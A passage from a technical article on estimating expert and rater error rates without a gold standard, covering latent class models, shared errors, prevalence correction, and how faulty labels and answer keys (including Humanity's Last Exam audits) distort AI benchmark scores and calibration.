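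Dividing by the square root of the product of the covariances cancels every $J$:

$$V = \frac{t}{\sqrt{c_{12}\,c_{13}\,c_{23}}} = \frac{1-2p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}, \qquad p = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \frac{V}{\sqrt{V^2+4}}\right).$$

The first formula then gives each $J$, and the error rates follow:

$$Se_j = q_j + (1-p)J_j, \qquad 1 - Sp_j = q_j - pJ_j.$$

For the three radiologists who read the asbestos workers' X-rays, the covariances are 0.0236 for readers 1 and 2, 0.0287 for readers 1 and 3, and 0.0232 for readers 2 and 3. The three-way moment is 0.0156. These give a $V$ of 3.93 and a prevalence of 5.4%. Reader 1's $J$ is 0.754, so this reader's sensitivity is 0.052 + 0.946 × 0.754, or 76.5%, and the false alarm rate is 1.1%. The EM algorithm reached the same answers after many rounds.

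Pepe and Janes (2005), in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis*, derived equivalent formulas to show practitioners how the method turns labels into error rates. They were intrigued that the estimated prevalence depends only on $V$, not directly on how often each rater says yes. The three-way moment, $t$, may explain why. When positives are rare, the few positive items push all three labels far above their averages, while the many negatives push them slightly below. Multiplying the three departures gives large ones more weight, so $t$ is positive. When half the items are positive, the contributions from positives and negatives cancel, and $t$ is zero.

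The third rater has to be informative. If rater 3 is guessing, $J_3$ is zero, so $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ are also zero. The analyst then has useful labels from only two raters, and the formula for $J_1$ divides zero by zero.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

These formulas attribute all agreement beyond chance to the true class. If two raters also make the same mistakes, the model counts those mistakes as evidence of accuracy.

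Suppose that half the items are positive and three raters each have 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. If all their errors were independent, raters 1 and 2 would both be wrong on 4% of items. Suppose that they share some errors, with a covariance of 0.04 within each class, so they are both wrong on 8%. Their overall covariance rises from 0.09 to 0.13, while their covariances with rater 3 stay at 0.09. By symmetry, $t$ is still zero and the estimated prevalence is still 50%, but

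$$J_1^2 = \frac{0.13 \times 0.09}{0.09 \times 0.25} = 0.52, \qquad J_3^2 = \frac{0.09 \times 0.09}{0.13 \times 0.25} \approx 0.25.$$

The model therefore rates the first two raters as 86% accurate and the independent one as 75% accurate. The next table shows how this error grows. The last two columns give the probability that an item is positive when raters 1 and 2 say yes and rater 3 says no:

| Raters 1 and 2 both wrong | Estimated accuracy, raters 1 and 2 | Estimated accuracy, rater 3 | Probability, according to the model | True probability |
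|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 8% | 86% | 75% | 93% | 68% |
| 12% | 91% | 72% | 98% | 60% |
| 20% | 100% | 68% | 100% | 50% |

In the last row, raters 1 and 2 always give the same label. The model estimates that they are never wrong, although they mislabel one item in five. Rater 3, whose independent opinion is the most valuable of the three, gets the lowest estimated accuracy. The model fits the labels perfectly in every row.

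This could have happened in the asbestos study. Walter and Irwig note that clinicians with similar training are likely to misclassify the same patients, and that their results are consistent with shared errors by readers 1 and 3. The ratio $J_1/J_2$ equals $c_{13}/c_{23}$, so reader 2 looks worse than reader 1 because readers 1 and 3 agree more often than readers 2 and 3 do. If shared errors accounted for about nine of the 53 men whom readers 1 and 3 both flagged, all three readers would have nearly the same $J$, and reader 2 would simply have a lower threshold for calling an X-ray positive.

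### Two comparisons with the truth

Pepe and Janes applied the three-rater model to three hearing tests given to 666 people whose hearing had also been measured by a gold standard. They hid the gold standard from the model and then compared:

| Test | Sensitivity, model | Sensitivity, true | False alarm rate, model | False alarm rate, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 66% | 13% | 40% |
| 2 | 76% | 62% | 13% | 36% |
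| 3 | 90% | 75% | 31% | 54% |

The model also estimated the prevalence of hearing impairment at 54%, when it was 42%. It gave people who failed all three tests a 99% chance of being impaired, but only 63% of them were. The covariance between the first two tests explains these errors. It was 0.111, and true hearing status accounts for only 0.017 of that. The rest came from something else that affected both tests.

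The second comparison, reported by Spencer, uses a survey by Kreuter, Yan and Tourangeau that asked 954 University of Maryland graduates three differently worded questions about whether they had ever received a D or an F. The model estimated that the first question missed 2% of those who had and the third missed 1%, but the registrar's records showed that they missed 26% and 25%. Someone who has forgotten a bad grade, or would rather not mention it, will probably deny it however the question is worded, so the model's positive class was closer to the graduates who would admit to a bad grade than to all those who had received one.

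Spencer, building on a 1988 result by Uebersax, explains when such models will be too optimistic. Suppose that a rater says yes to a share $F$ of the items in the model's negative class and to a larger share $S$ of those in its positive class. If a fraction $w$ of the truly negative items have ended up in the positive class, and the labels depend on the truth only through the model's classes, then

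$$\text{true false alarm rate} = (1-w)F + wS.$$

This is at least as large as $F$, the rate the model reports. The same argument applies to missed cases. Under these conditions, the model's classes make the raters look as good as possible. In the example with 80% accurate raters, the conditions fail for rater 3, whose labels still follow the truth where the model's classes depart from it, so the model underrates this rater.

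### Why a good fit proves little

With three raters, checking how well the model fits cannot detect shared errors, because seven unknowns can match seven proportions exactly. Pepe and Janes therefore caution strongly against using the method with only three tests. The published version of their paper, *Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007), concludes that analysts need to justify their assumptions about dependence with a clear definition of the disease and knowledge of how the tests work.

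Four raters give six more observed proportions than the model has unknowns, so its fit can be tested, but the test is often weak. In simulations based on three real studies, van Smeden, Oberski and colleagues (2016, *Problems in detecting misfit of latent class models in diagnostic research*) found that, at the usual sample sizes, such tests can miss violations of the model's assumptions that are large enough to matter.

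Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, simulated 1,000 datasets for each of 504 combinations of sample size, prevalence, accuracy and dependence. Each dataset had four tests, and the only shared errors were between tests 1 and 2 among people with the disease. The standard model overestimated the sensitivity of these two tests by a median of 9 percentage points, and by about 40 points or more in one dataset in forty. Its 95% intervals contained their true sensitivities only about 18% of the time.

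Checks of overall fit detected a problem in 65–74% of the datasets, depending on the method, and in 42–59% of those with 500 people. Checks meant to identify the tests responsible did much worse. The most sensitive one flagged the correct pair in 12% of datasets but flagged tests 3 and 4, which shared no errors, in 65%.

This happened in one simulated setting, where all four tests had 90% sensitivity and specificity and half of the people had the disease. Shared errors raised agreement between tests 1 and 2 to 87%, compared with 82% for every other pair. Fitting the model's error rates to the higher figure led it to predict 86% for tests 1 and 2 but only 79% for tests 3 and 4, so the misfit appeared between tests 3 and 4. An analyst who then added a link between those two tests would be correcting the wrong pair.

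The checks worked as intended when the independent tests were much more accurate than the others. When tests 3 and 4 were 90% accurate and tests 1 and 2 were 60% accurate, the model based its classes on tests 3 and 4. Its estimates were unbiased, and the most sensitive check identified the correct pair every time.

An analyst who knows that errors are related must still choose how to model the relationship. Koukounari, Jamil and colleagues (2021), in *Latent Class Analysis*, compare two common choices for studies of schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease. In one, each person has a hidden trait, such as the intensity of infection, that shifts every test's chance of a positive result. In the other, all tests are right about some people and can err only on the rest. Albert and Dodd (2004), in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*, showed that choosing the wrong structure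 can bias estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, and that comparing likelihoods may not reveal the mistake when there are few tests. These two structures are typically very difficult to tell apart with ten tests or fewer (Koukounari et al., 2021), and few labelling projects have more than ten raters per item.

A third kind of item can cause the same trouble. Suppose that 10% of men have pleural thickening and another 10% have a layer of fat that looks similar on an X-ray. Three radiologists each flag 90% of the thickened cases, 60% of the men with fat and 5% of everyone else, with independent errors within each group. A two-class model fits the labels exactly and gives these answers:

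| | Estimated | True |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 18% | 10% |
| Sensitivity | 81% | 90% |
| Specificity | 94% | 89% |

The model's positive class includes many of the men with fat. A fourth radiologist of the same quality would make the misfit detectable in principle. But the predicted share of X-rays with any given number of positive votes would be off by at most about one percentage point, and a standard test on 500 X-rays would usually miss an error that small.

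### Models that allow for dependence

Analysts can add terms for shared errors, but each term is another unknown to estimate from the same labels. Four raters form six pairs, so allowing every pair to share errors in both classes adds 12 unknowns to the original nine. The labels supply only 15 proportions from which to estimate all 21. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, encountered this problem in veterinary medicine, where adding terms for shared errors left too little information for a unique estimate.

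The analyst therefore has to know which raters are likely to share errors. In *Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues (2026) simulated data resembling several real studies, including one of childhood tuberculosis with five tests. Three of those tests look for the bacteria, so they are more likely to be positive together in children who carry many of them. When the researchers specified the correct pairs of dependent tests, the bias was much smaller than when they assumed independence, but it did not disappear. With 2,000 simulated children, even the model that had generated the data overestimated the sensitivity of two tests by about 7 percentage points, although a larger sample reduced the error.

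They also tried including a dependence term for every pair of tests, with priors that pull each term towards zero unless the data strongly support it. This worked about as well as knowing the right pairs when the tests' errors were related only among people with the disease. When four of the five tests shared errors among people with and without the disease, the estimates were more biased, and with 5,000 people the fitting procedure did not converge for around half of the datasets.

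*Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* (2023) recommends allowing for dependence between tests' errors even when researchers are unsure that it exists, because doing so reduces precision only slightly. Its simulations involved 500 people, four related blood tests and a bacterial culture. When the blood tests' errors were related among infected people, the 95% intervals from models that ignored this contained the tests' true sensitivity only about 80% of the time. However, the recommended model had an important advantage because the researchers had built in the fact that the culture's errors were independent of the blood tests' errors.

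### What priors can and cannot supply

Informative priors can replace missing equations. If earlier research has established that rater 1 has 80% sensitivity and specificity, only three unknowns remain in the two-rater example. The solution is a prevalence of 50% and the same sensitivity and specificity for rater 2.

New data gradually outweigh a mistaken prior in an identifiable model, but not in the two-rater model, where different explanations fit the labels equally well however many items there are. If the analyst wrongly believes that rater 1 is 90% accurate, the same labels imply that rater 2 is 72.5% accurate, and a million more items would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. An analyst with two raters, or with three who may share errors, should therefore report the results under several plausible priors.

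### How much a verified subset helps

A more reliable remedy is to find out the true class of some items. Albert and Dodd (2008), in *On Estimating Diagnostic Accuracy From Studies With Multiple Raters*, examined models that combine verified and unverified items. For a verified item, the likelihood contains only the term for the known class, not a sum over both, so raters' errors, including shared ones, can be observed. The US National Institutes of Health summary *Evaluating Diagnostics in the Absence of a Gold Standard* reports that verifying even a small percentage of items made the estimates insensitive to the assumed form of dependence. Koukounari and colleagues concluded from their simulations that partial verification is necessary where schistosomiasis is rare.

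The example of three raters with 80% accuracy shows why a small number of verified items can be enough. The model that assumes independence estimates that raters 1 and 2 are each 86% accurate, so it predicts that both will be wrong on 1.9% of items, but they are both wrong on 8%. Among 200 verified items, the model predicts about four joint errors, while the analyst would find about 16. This difference is much stronger evidence against the model than a test of fit could provide, since the model fits the labels perfectly.

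The analyst should choose the items at random, or at least give every item a known chance of selection. Checking only the items on which raters 1 and 2 disagree would reveal none of these 16 errors, because both raters gave the same wrong label each time. If verification is expensive, it makes sense to spend much of the budget on items where raters with similar training agree.

Verifying a small share of the items does little to correct the estimates if the model still assumes independent errors. If 200 of 10,000 items were verified, for example, the other 9,800 would dominate the estimates and keep them close to the wrong answer. The analyst should either add a term for the shared errors, which the verified items can help to estimate, or calculate the error rates from the verified items alone.

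### Errors that the whole profession shares

Adding more experts does not help if they all learned the same mistake. Suppose that half of all items are truly positive, and half the items in each class are so easy that every expert labels them correctly. On each hard item, 70% of experts are right. Then a quarter of all items get a unanimous yes, a quarter a unanimous no, a quarter 70% yes votes, and a quarter 30% yes votes.

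Suppose instead that a standard textbook describes a misleading sign, so that only 30% of experts are right on each hard item. The hard positives now get 30% yes votes and the hard negatives get 70%, so the overall distribution of votes is the same as before. The experts' average accuracy is 85% in the first case and 65% in the second, but even labels from a million experts could not distinguish the two cases.

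Verification solves this only if it does not depend on the same textbook. A senior radiologist who trained with the others would confirm the mistake. The registrar's records revealed the graduates' missing grades because the records did not rely on anyone's memory. The laboratory cultures in Hui and Walter's comparison were similarly independent of the skin tests. Years of follow-up may provide a similar check for a suspected melanoma, at least if the surgeon has not already removed the lesion.

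Some questions have no such outside evidence, and for some of these it is unclear what the true class would be. Spencer gives the example of a defendant who committed the crime but whose guilt the prosecution failed to prove. The correct verdict is "guilty" if the question is what happened, and "not guilty" if it is what the evidence established. Fitting a model to judges' and juries' verdicts can't determine which meaning is intended, so the analyst has to say which one the error rates refer to.

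When planning a new study, it is better to choose raters whose mistakes have different causes than to add more raters of the same kind. For human experts, this means recruiting people who trained in different places or who use different evidence. Language models trained on similar data may share as many mistakes as colleagues from the same school.

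## What goes wrong when labels are taken as definitive

Most people who use expert labels never estimate how often the experts are wrong. They count the labels, or score a computer system against them, as if every label were correct. Random mistakes sometimes do little harm when the labels are used to train a classifier, but they can badly distort a count or a test score. The distortion is worst when positive cases are rare or the system being tested is very accurate.

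### Counting rare conditions

Suppose that 2% of a hospital's patients have a certain condition, and that the reviewers who label the records have 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The share of records they label positive is

$$q = \pi\,Se + (1-\pi)(1-Sp) = 0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.05 = 6.7\%.$$

A direct count gives more than three times the true figure, because 73% of the positive labels are false alarms.

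If the error rates are known, solving the equation for the prevalence removes the bias. Epidemiologists call the result the Rogan-Gladen formula, after a paper of 1978:

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1} = \frac{0.067 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.017}{0.85} = 2\%.$$

*Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* (Sherwin, 2022) gives an equivalent formula for numbers of patients. The reviewers label 67 of 1,000 patients positive, but they would label 50 positive even if nobody had the condition. Dividing the excess of 17 by 0.85 gives 20 true cases. Sherwin also derives formulas that correct a new test's measured sensitivity and specificity when the reference standard is imperfect.

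Label errors also distort comparisons over time, even if the reviewers never change. If the prevalence doubles from 2% to 4%, the share of positive labels rises from 6.7% to 8.4%, an increase of only a quarter. Someone who took the labels at face value would overestimate how common the condition is and underestimate how much it has increased.

The correction is only as good as the error rates that go into it. When positives are rare, specificity matters most:

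| Specificity the analyst assumes | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
| 93% | −0.4% |
| 94% | 0.8% |
| 95% | 2.0% |
| 96% | 3.1% |

A negative prevalence is impossible, so an analyst who gets one can tell that the assumed specificity is probably too low. The other wrong answers look reasonable, so the analyst can't spot the error from the result alone. Measuring a specificity of 95% to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 truly negative records, which is more than many projects can verify. An analyst without that measurement should report a range of corrected figures.

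### Scoring a system against fallible labels

Now suppose that experts have labelled a test set of yes-or-no items and that 10% of their labels are wrong at random. A perfect system disagrees with every wrong label, so it scores 90%. If a system's true accuracy is $a$, a share $e$ of the labels is wrong, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, then

$$\text{measured accuracy} = a(1-e) + (1-a)e.$$

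If the labels on a two-class task are 90% accurate and their errors are independent of the system's, a system that is right on 95% of items scores 86%. Half a percentage point of that score comes from items that the system and the label both get wrong, which are counted as correct.

Errors of this kind compress the differences between systems but keep the systems in the right order. The gap between the perfect system and the other one shrinks from five points to four. The effect on error rates is larger, and it grows as systems improve. *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels* (Randall and Heisenberg, 2026) cites a calculation by Lam and Stork for a classifier that is wrong on 6% of items. If 1% of the test labels are wrong, its measured error rate is about 6.9%, which is 15% higher than the true rate. By the same arithmetic, the measured error rate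 of a classifier that is wrong on 1% of items would be almost double its true rate.

The order can change when a system shares the experts' mistakes. Let $w$ be the share of items on which the system is wrong and $s$ the share on which the system and the label are both wrong. For yes-or-no items,

$$\text{measured accuracy} = 1 - e - w + 2s.$$

With 10% of labels wrong, four systems might compare as follows:

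| System | True accuracy | Errors shared with the labels | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | none | 90% |
| Makes unrelated errors | 95% | 0.5% of items | 86% |
| Partly imitates the experts | 92% | 6% of items | 94% |
| Copies every expert error | 90% | 10% of items | 100% |

The least accurate system can rank first on a test if its developers trained it on labels from the same experts who labelled the test. If a pathologist habitually calls borderline moles melanoma, a system trained on that pathologist's labels will tend to do the same and will score well on a test that the pathologist labelled.

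Such a test can also hide that a system has overtaken the experts. A colleague who is wrong on 10% of items and shares half of these errors with the reference labels would score 90% by the formula, the same as the perfect system. Anyone comparing the two scores would conclude that the system had only matched a human expert.

Randall and Heisenberg describe a test in which some correct flood predictions were counted as errors. The system being tested predicted where floods would spread in the Italian region of Emilia-Romagna in May 2023. The people who mapped the real floods worked from satellite images and left areas under heavy cloud unmarked, although some were under water. The system correctly predicted flooding there, but only 52% of the area it flagged matched the map. When Randall and Heisenberg instead compared the two in large square patches, counting a patch as flooded if at least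 2.5% of it was, the match rose to 80%. Some of that rise would have happened even with a perfect map, because a large patch is easier to get right than a single pixel.

Marking mistakes also distort a system's measured accuracy when people mark its answers one at a time. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* shows that the Rogan-Gladen algebra applies here, with the system's accuracy in place of the prevalence. If markers accept 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, a system with 50% accuracy appears to have 57.5%, and one with 98% appears to have 93.5%. The two kinds of mistake cancel only when the true accuracy is 80%.

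### Calibration measured against noisy labels

Many systems give a probability instead of a yes or no. A system is *calibrated* if its probabilities match the facts, so that 80% of the items it rates at 80% are truly positive. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the two. If $Z$ is the predicted probability and $Y$ is 1 for a truly positive item and 0 otherwise, it is

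$$\text{ECE} = E\big[\,|E(Y \mid Z) - Z|\,\big].$$

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (Hanada and Futami, 2026) shows how fallible labels distort measured calibration. If a perfectly calibrated system is compared with a rater who has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, the rater labels as positive 74% of the items the system rates at 80% and 14% of those it rates at 5%. The system seems overconfident at both ends of the scale, although its probabilities are correct. Labeling more items does not remove this bias, and a majority vote of several raters is not guaranteed to remove it.

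The system itself gets worse when a developer recalibrates it, that is, adjusts it to match the labels. Here recalibration would turn a correct 80% into 74% and a correct 5% into 14%.

Hanada and Futami's remedy is to replace each label $A$ (1 or 0) with a corrected value,

$$U = \frac{A - (1-Sp)}{Se + Sp - 1},$$

which is the Rogan-Gladen formula applied to a single label. In the example, a positive label becomes 1.125 and a negative one becomes −0.125. Neither is a possible probability, but if 74% of the labels are positive, the average is exactly 0.80. When the raters' error rates are unknown, the method estimates them with the Dawid-Skene model if there are at least three raters. With two raters, it uses Hui and Walter's approach, with the system's low-scoring and high-scoring items as the two populations.

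To test this, Hanada and Futami trained several kinds of classifier on four public datasets, then simulated two to four raters who mislabelled other items from the same data. They recalibrated the classifiers with those labels and used the original labels to measure the result. The table gives expected calibration errors in percentage points:

| Dataset | Before recalibration | Recalibrated to noisy labels | Recalibrated to corrected labels |
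|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.6 | 12.2 | 3.0 |
| Credit default | 8.4 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| Mortgages | 6.4 | 15.3 | 4.4 |
| Medical spending | 10.7 | 19.1 | 12.1 |

These results are for temperature scaling, which uses a single number to make all the probabilities more or less extreme. Recalibrating to the noisy labels increased every classifier's average error, while recalibrating to the corrected labels reduced it on three of the four datasets. A more flexible method sets a separate probability for each range of scores. With corrected labels, it reduced the error to between 0.8 and 2.4 points on all four datasets.

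Another experiment used real human labels for photographs of animals and vehicles. Recalibrating a classifier to the average human label reduced its error against those labels from 2.8 points to 0.45, but increased its error against the dataset's original labels. A developer who had only the human labels would have mistaken a change that made the system worse for an improvement.

Like the plain Dawid-Skene model, the correction assumes that all items in a class are equally hard. The simulated labels were generated that way, but real experts make more mistakes on borderline items. A system tends to give these items middling scores, so the correction will usually be imperfect for them. The results on the photographs are somewhat reassuring, because those raters may not have met the assumption, but they come from one dataset with a simple question.

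### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

The same problems affect the answer keys of benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers use to compare AI systems. Randall and Heisenberg recount an influential 2021 audit in which Northcutt and colleagues estimated that an average of at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular datasets were wrong. They found wrong labels on 6% of the validation images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and showed that even a small number of wrong labels can lead developers to choose the worse of two models. Errors can also spread when benchmark makers reuse answers without checking them. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found mistakes from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in later benchmarks made this way.

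Humanity's Last Exam has attracted more scrutiny than most benchmarks. It contains 2,500 questions on subjects from mathematics to classics, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Its makers, the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026), describe the review process in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. Reviewers with graduate degrees examined the submissions, but because the questions were so specialised, the makers did not expect them to verify each worked solution in full. Three later audits reported very different error rates, partly because each defined an error differently.

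In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for searching scientific literature, used human review and AI analysis to check the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse found answers directly contradicted by peer-reviewed research in 29% of these questions, with a margin of 3.7 percentage points. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. FutureHouse objected that laboratories have made only five atoms of oganesson, that it is probably a solid, and that published tables of the Earth's noble gases leave it out.

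The benchmark's makers responded with their own check of biology, chemistry and health questions, and reported that experts disagreed with the key on about 18%. Several reviewers examined each question, and it counted as disputed only if more than one disagreed with the key. Counting questions with a single dissenter would have raised the figure to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. The makers defend the stricter rule by pointing out that one reviewer sometimes knew of a decades-old paper that confirmed an answer the others had doubted. But a lone dissenter can also be the only reviewer who has noticed a mistake, so neither rule is reliable on its own. For the whole benchmark, the makers had students from leading US universities solve samples of 200 questions in full, and estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4%.

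In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. A question passed unchanged only if experts confirmed that it was clear and that its answer was correct, and only 668 passed. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for another 1,143, and a third group chose between the repairs or combined them. The remaining 689 stayed uncertain, for example because experts could not agree or because the answer relied on an unstated assumption.

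Some of the 1,143 questions needed repairs only to the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, and many uncertain questions may be sound, so these numbers do not mean that three-quarters of the keys are wrong. But when experts did find a fault in an answer, the answer was usually plainly incorrect, not just badly worded. For example, one key named the wrong part of the brainstem as the source of a complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements.

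After the revision, the scores of leading models rose by about 7 to 10 percentage points overall, and by 30 to 40 points on questions whose text or answer had changed. The models' ranking on the full benchmark stayed the same, but on the changed questions GPT-5.2 moved from third place, with 14%, to first, with 52%. Its calibration error on those questions fell from 63 to 28 points, which means that much of its apparent overconfidence came from bad questions and answer keys.

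Zhai and colleagues also had AI models attempt each question eight times. Widespread failure by strong models on a question could prompt experts to recheck it, and models suggested some of the repairs. Human experts made the final decisions, but they were probably less likely to recheck a wrong answer key that matched the models' answers. If so, some of the remaining errors inflate the models' scores.

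### How a filter for hard questions collects wrong keys

Part of the error rate may come from how the makers chose their questions. They wanted questions that existing models could not answer, and a model that answers correctly will seem to fail if the answer key is wrong.

Imagine that specialists write 1,000 questions and that 5% of the keys are wrong. Models answer 90% of the 950 sound questions correctly, so they miss 95 of them. They also appear to miss all 50 questions with wrong keys, assuming that they never happen to give the same wrong answer. If the organisers keep only the questions that models "miss", they keep 145, of which 50 have wrong keys. The filter has raised the error rate from 5% to 34%. In general, if a share $e$ of the original keys is wrong and models answer a share $a$ of sound questions correctly,

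$$\text{share of wrong keys among kept questions} = \frac{e}{e + (1-e)(1-a)}.$$

The problem gets worse as models improve, because fewer sound questions survive the filter:

| Models' accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions kept, of 950 | Wrong keys kept, of 50 | Share of kept keys that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 99% | 9.5 | 50 | 84% |

The wrong keys also mean that a system answering all 145 kept questions correctly would score only 66%. To score higher, it would have to reproduce some of the wrong answers, either by making the same mistakes or because the key had leaked into its training data.

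Contributors to Humanity's Last Exam had to test their questions on several leading models before submitting them. A question with a short exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if all but one did. Of more than 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 reached human review. If each attempt had been a separate question, and 3% had wrong answer keys and all passed the model test, they would have made up about 16% of the 13,000. This is only an illustration, since contributors could revise a question and try again, and reviewers will have removed some of the errors. But it shows that the error rate can be high even when contributors are careful. FutureHouse also blamed the incentive to write questions that models would get wrong, for which the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes.

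Faulty questions and answer keys can account for most of the errors that a strong model still appears to make on a published benchmark. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, gave GPT-5.6-Sol up to five attempts at each of the 202 text-only physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It was marked wrong on every attempt at 98 of them. Physicists who reviewed these 98 attributed 86 to a faulty question or key, 4 to the automatic grader and 8 to the model. One key gave −√2 as the ratio of two quantities that can never be negative. The person who wrote it had made a mistake in the last line of arithmetic, and the right answer was 2 − √2.

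### Checking only the disagreements

Reviewing only the items on which a model and the experts disagree finds errors efficiently. Like adjudication, though, it misses shared errors, so it is a poor way to measure accuracy.

Consider 1,000 yes-or-no items on which the experts and a system are each wrong 100 times, with 60 of those errors in common. A flawless auditor re-examines every disagreement:

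| | Items | Does the auditor see them? | Result for the system after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 860 | No | Right |
| Only the experts wrong | 40 | Yes | Right |
| Only the system wrong | 40 | Yes | Wrong |
| Both wrong | 60 | No | Right |

The system's true accuracy is 90%, but it scored 92% before the audit and 96% after. The auditor made no mistakes and corrected 40 of the 80 labels that disagreed with the system, yet the error in the estimate grew from 2 to 6 percentage points. Settling the 80 disagreements by coin toss would also give a score of about 96%. Every disagreement counts against the system before the audit, so the audit can only raise the score or leave it unchanged.

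Medical researchers call this procedure discrepancy analysis. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a systematic review of ways to assess tests without a gold standard, reports that statisticians typically advise against it because its estimates are biased. Laboratories still use it. In *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay*, researchers compared two tests for respiratory viruses. When the tests disagreed about influenza, RSV or the virus that causes COVID-19, they ran a third test and took the majority result as correct. They did not retest samples where the first two tests agreed, so an infection that both tests missed would still have been counted as a true negative.

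The physics audit has the same limitation. Ansari and colleagues removed the 86 faulty questions, and the model's average score over four new attempts rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The 116 questions left were the 12 remaining failures and 104 unreviewed questions on which the model's answer had matched the key. Removing 86 questions that the model nearly always failed would be enough to produce a rise of this size. The original score equals about 95.5 correct answers out of 202, and 95.5 out of 116 is 82%.

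The reviewers were right to remove faulty questions, but they looked for them only among the model's failures. If the model and the answer key made the same mistake, the question stayed in the set and counted in the model's favour. Such matches are probably rare when the answer is a precise number, since two separate mistakes seldom produce the same number. They are more likely on multiple-choice questions, or when a well-known source contains the error.

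Another benchmark in the same study, on the physics of solids and liquids, provides better evidence because specialists reviewed all 50 questions, regardless of whether the model had answered them correctly. They found faults in 30, repaired 29 and dropped one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%. This supports the conclusion that faulty materials had hidden much of the model's ability.

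Auditors are fallible too. Two reviewers independently examined 196 of the rejected questions from four of the benchmarks and agreed in only 71% of cases on whether the question, the grader or the model was at fault. A third reviewer settled the disagreements. The reviewers could also see a preliminary review written by an AI model, which may have led them to make some of the same mistakes.

Chew and Williams's remedy for adjudication, reviewing some of the agreed items too, also works here. In the example of 1,000 items, 60 of the 920 agreed items are shared errors. A random check of 100 agreed items would find six or seven, enough to show that the 96% is too high but not to estimate the true figure precisely. The check must also use a different method from the original. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) traces errors in benchmarks where the same faulty logic produced the reference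 answers and then confirmed them.

Reviewing only positive labels is a similar mistake, because it cannot reveal missed cases. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) describes an audit of LinkedIn job advertisements that a language model had sorted into remote and not remote. People who read a pilot sample of 350 advertisements without seeing the model's labels found 62 remote jobs it had missed and 8 it had wrongly flagged. After allowing for how the sample was drawn, missed jobs accounted for about 91% of the bias (interval 58% to 99%), so the next checks needed to focus on advertisements the model had not flagged. When the researchers added a rule based on the advertised location, missed jobs accounted for only about half of the bias, and further checks had to cover both flagged and unflagged advertisements.

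## Does modelling beat voting and adjudication in practice?

Models of rater error are usually at least as accurate as majority voting, and on real labels the gain is mostly between zero and six percentage points. The gain is largest when raters differ a lot in skill or err mainly in one direction. It disappears when raters are similar, and modelling can be less accurate than voting when some raters share mistakes or have labelled very few items. Adjudication is harder to compare with either method because it adds a new opinion, while voting and modelling use only the existing labels.

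### Voting and models on real labels

Li, Rubinstein and Cohn (2019), in *Truth Inference at Scale*, compared majority voting with nine existing methods and a new one on 19 collections of labels from online workers. The tasks included judging the sentiment of tweets, recognising dog breeds and assigning songs to genres. They treated the reference answers published with each collection as the truth.

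| Method | Average accuracy | p-value against voting |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 81.96% | |
| Dawid-Skene | 83.09% | 0.17 |
| Dawid-Skene with priors | 83.52% | 0.07 |
| One ability per rater, plus item difficulty | 83.05% | 0.03 |
| Li and colleagues' model, one weight per rater | 83.52% | 0.02 |

The p-value is the probability of results at least this favourable to the model if it were no better than voting. Dawid and Skene's original method therefore has no clear advantage here. According to the paper's abstract, most models do worse than voting, but in its table seven of the nine existing methods have a higher average than voting. The evidence is also weaker than 19 separate tests would provide, because the 19 collections overlap. One merges two of the others, and some contain new labels for the same items.

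Li and colleagues say the gains were small because most of the collections have at least five labels per item and labelling platforms let researchers screen out poor workers. Separate confusion matrices for each rater helped on photographs of faces and birds, where raters' accuracy varied between classes. They did less well on the songs, where ten genres meant 90 unknown probabilities in each rater's matrix and the average listener had supplied only 67 labels.

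Paun and colleagues found the same mixture of gains and ties on four datasets, again scored against published reference labels:

| Dataset | Items | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene | Hierarchical Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word meanings | 177 | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Order of events | 462 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Pairs of sentences | 800 | 90% | 92% | 93% |
| Phrase Detectives | 5,892 | 88% | 94% | 89% |

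On word meanings, nearly all the raters were more than 95% accurate, which left nothing for a model to correct. On the sentence pairs, the hierarchical model labelled about 24 more items correctly than voting did. Two simpler models that ignored differences between raters scored 89% on these pairs, slightly below voting, so the benefit came from modelling those differences.

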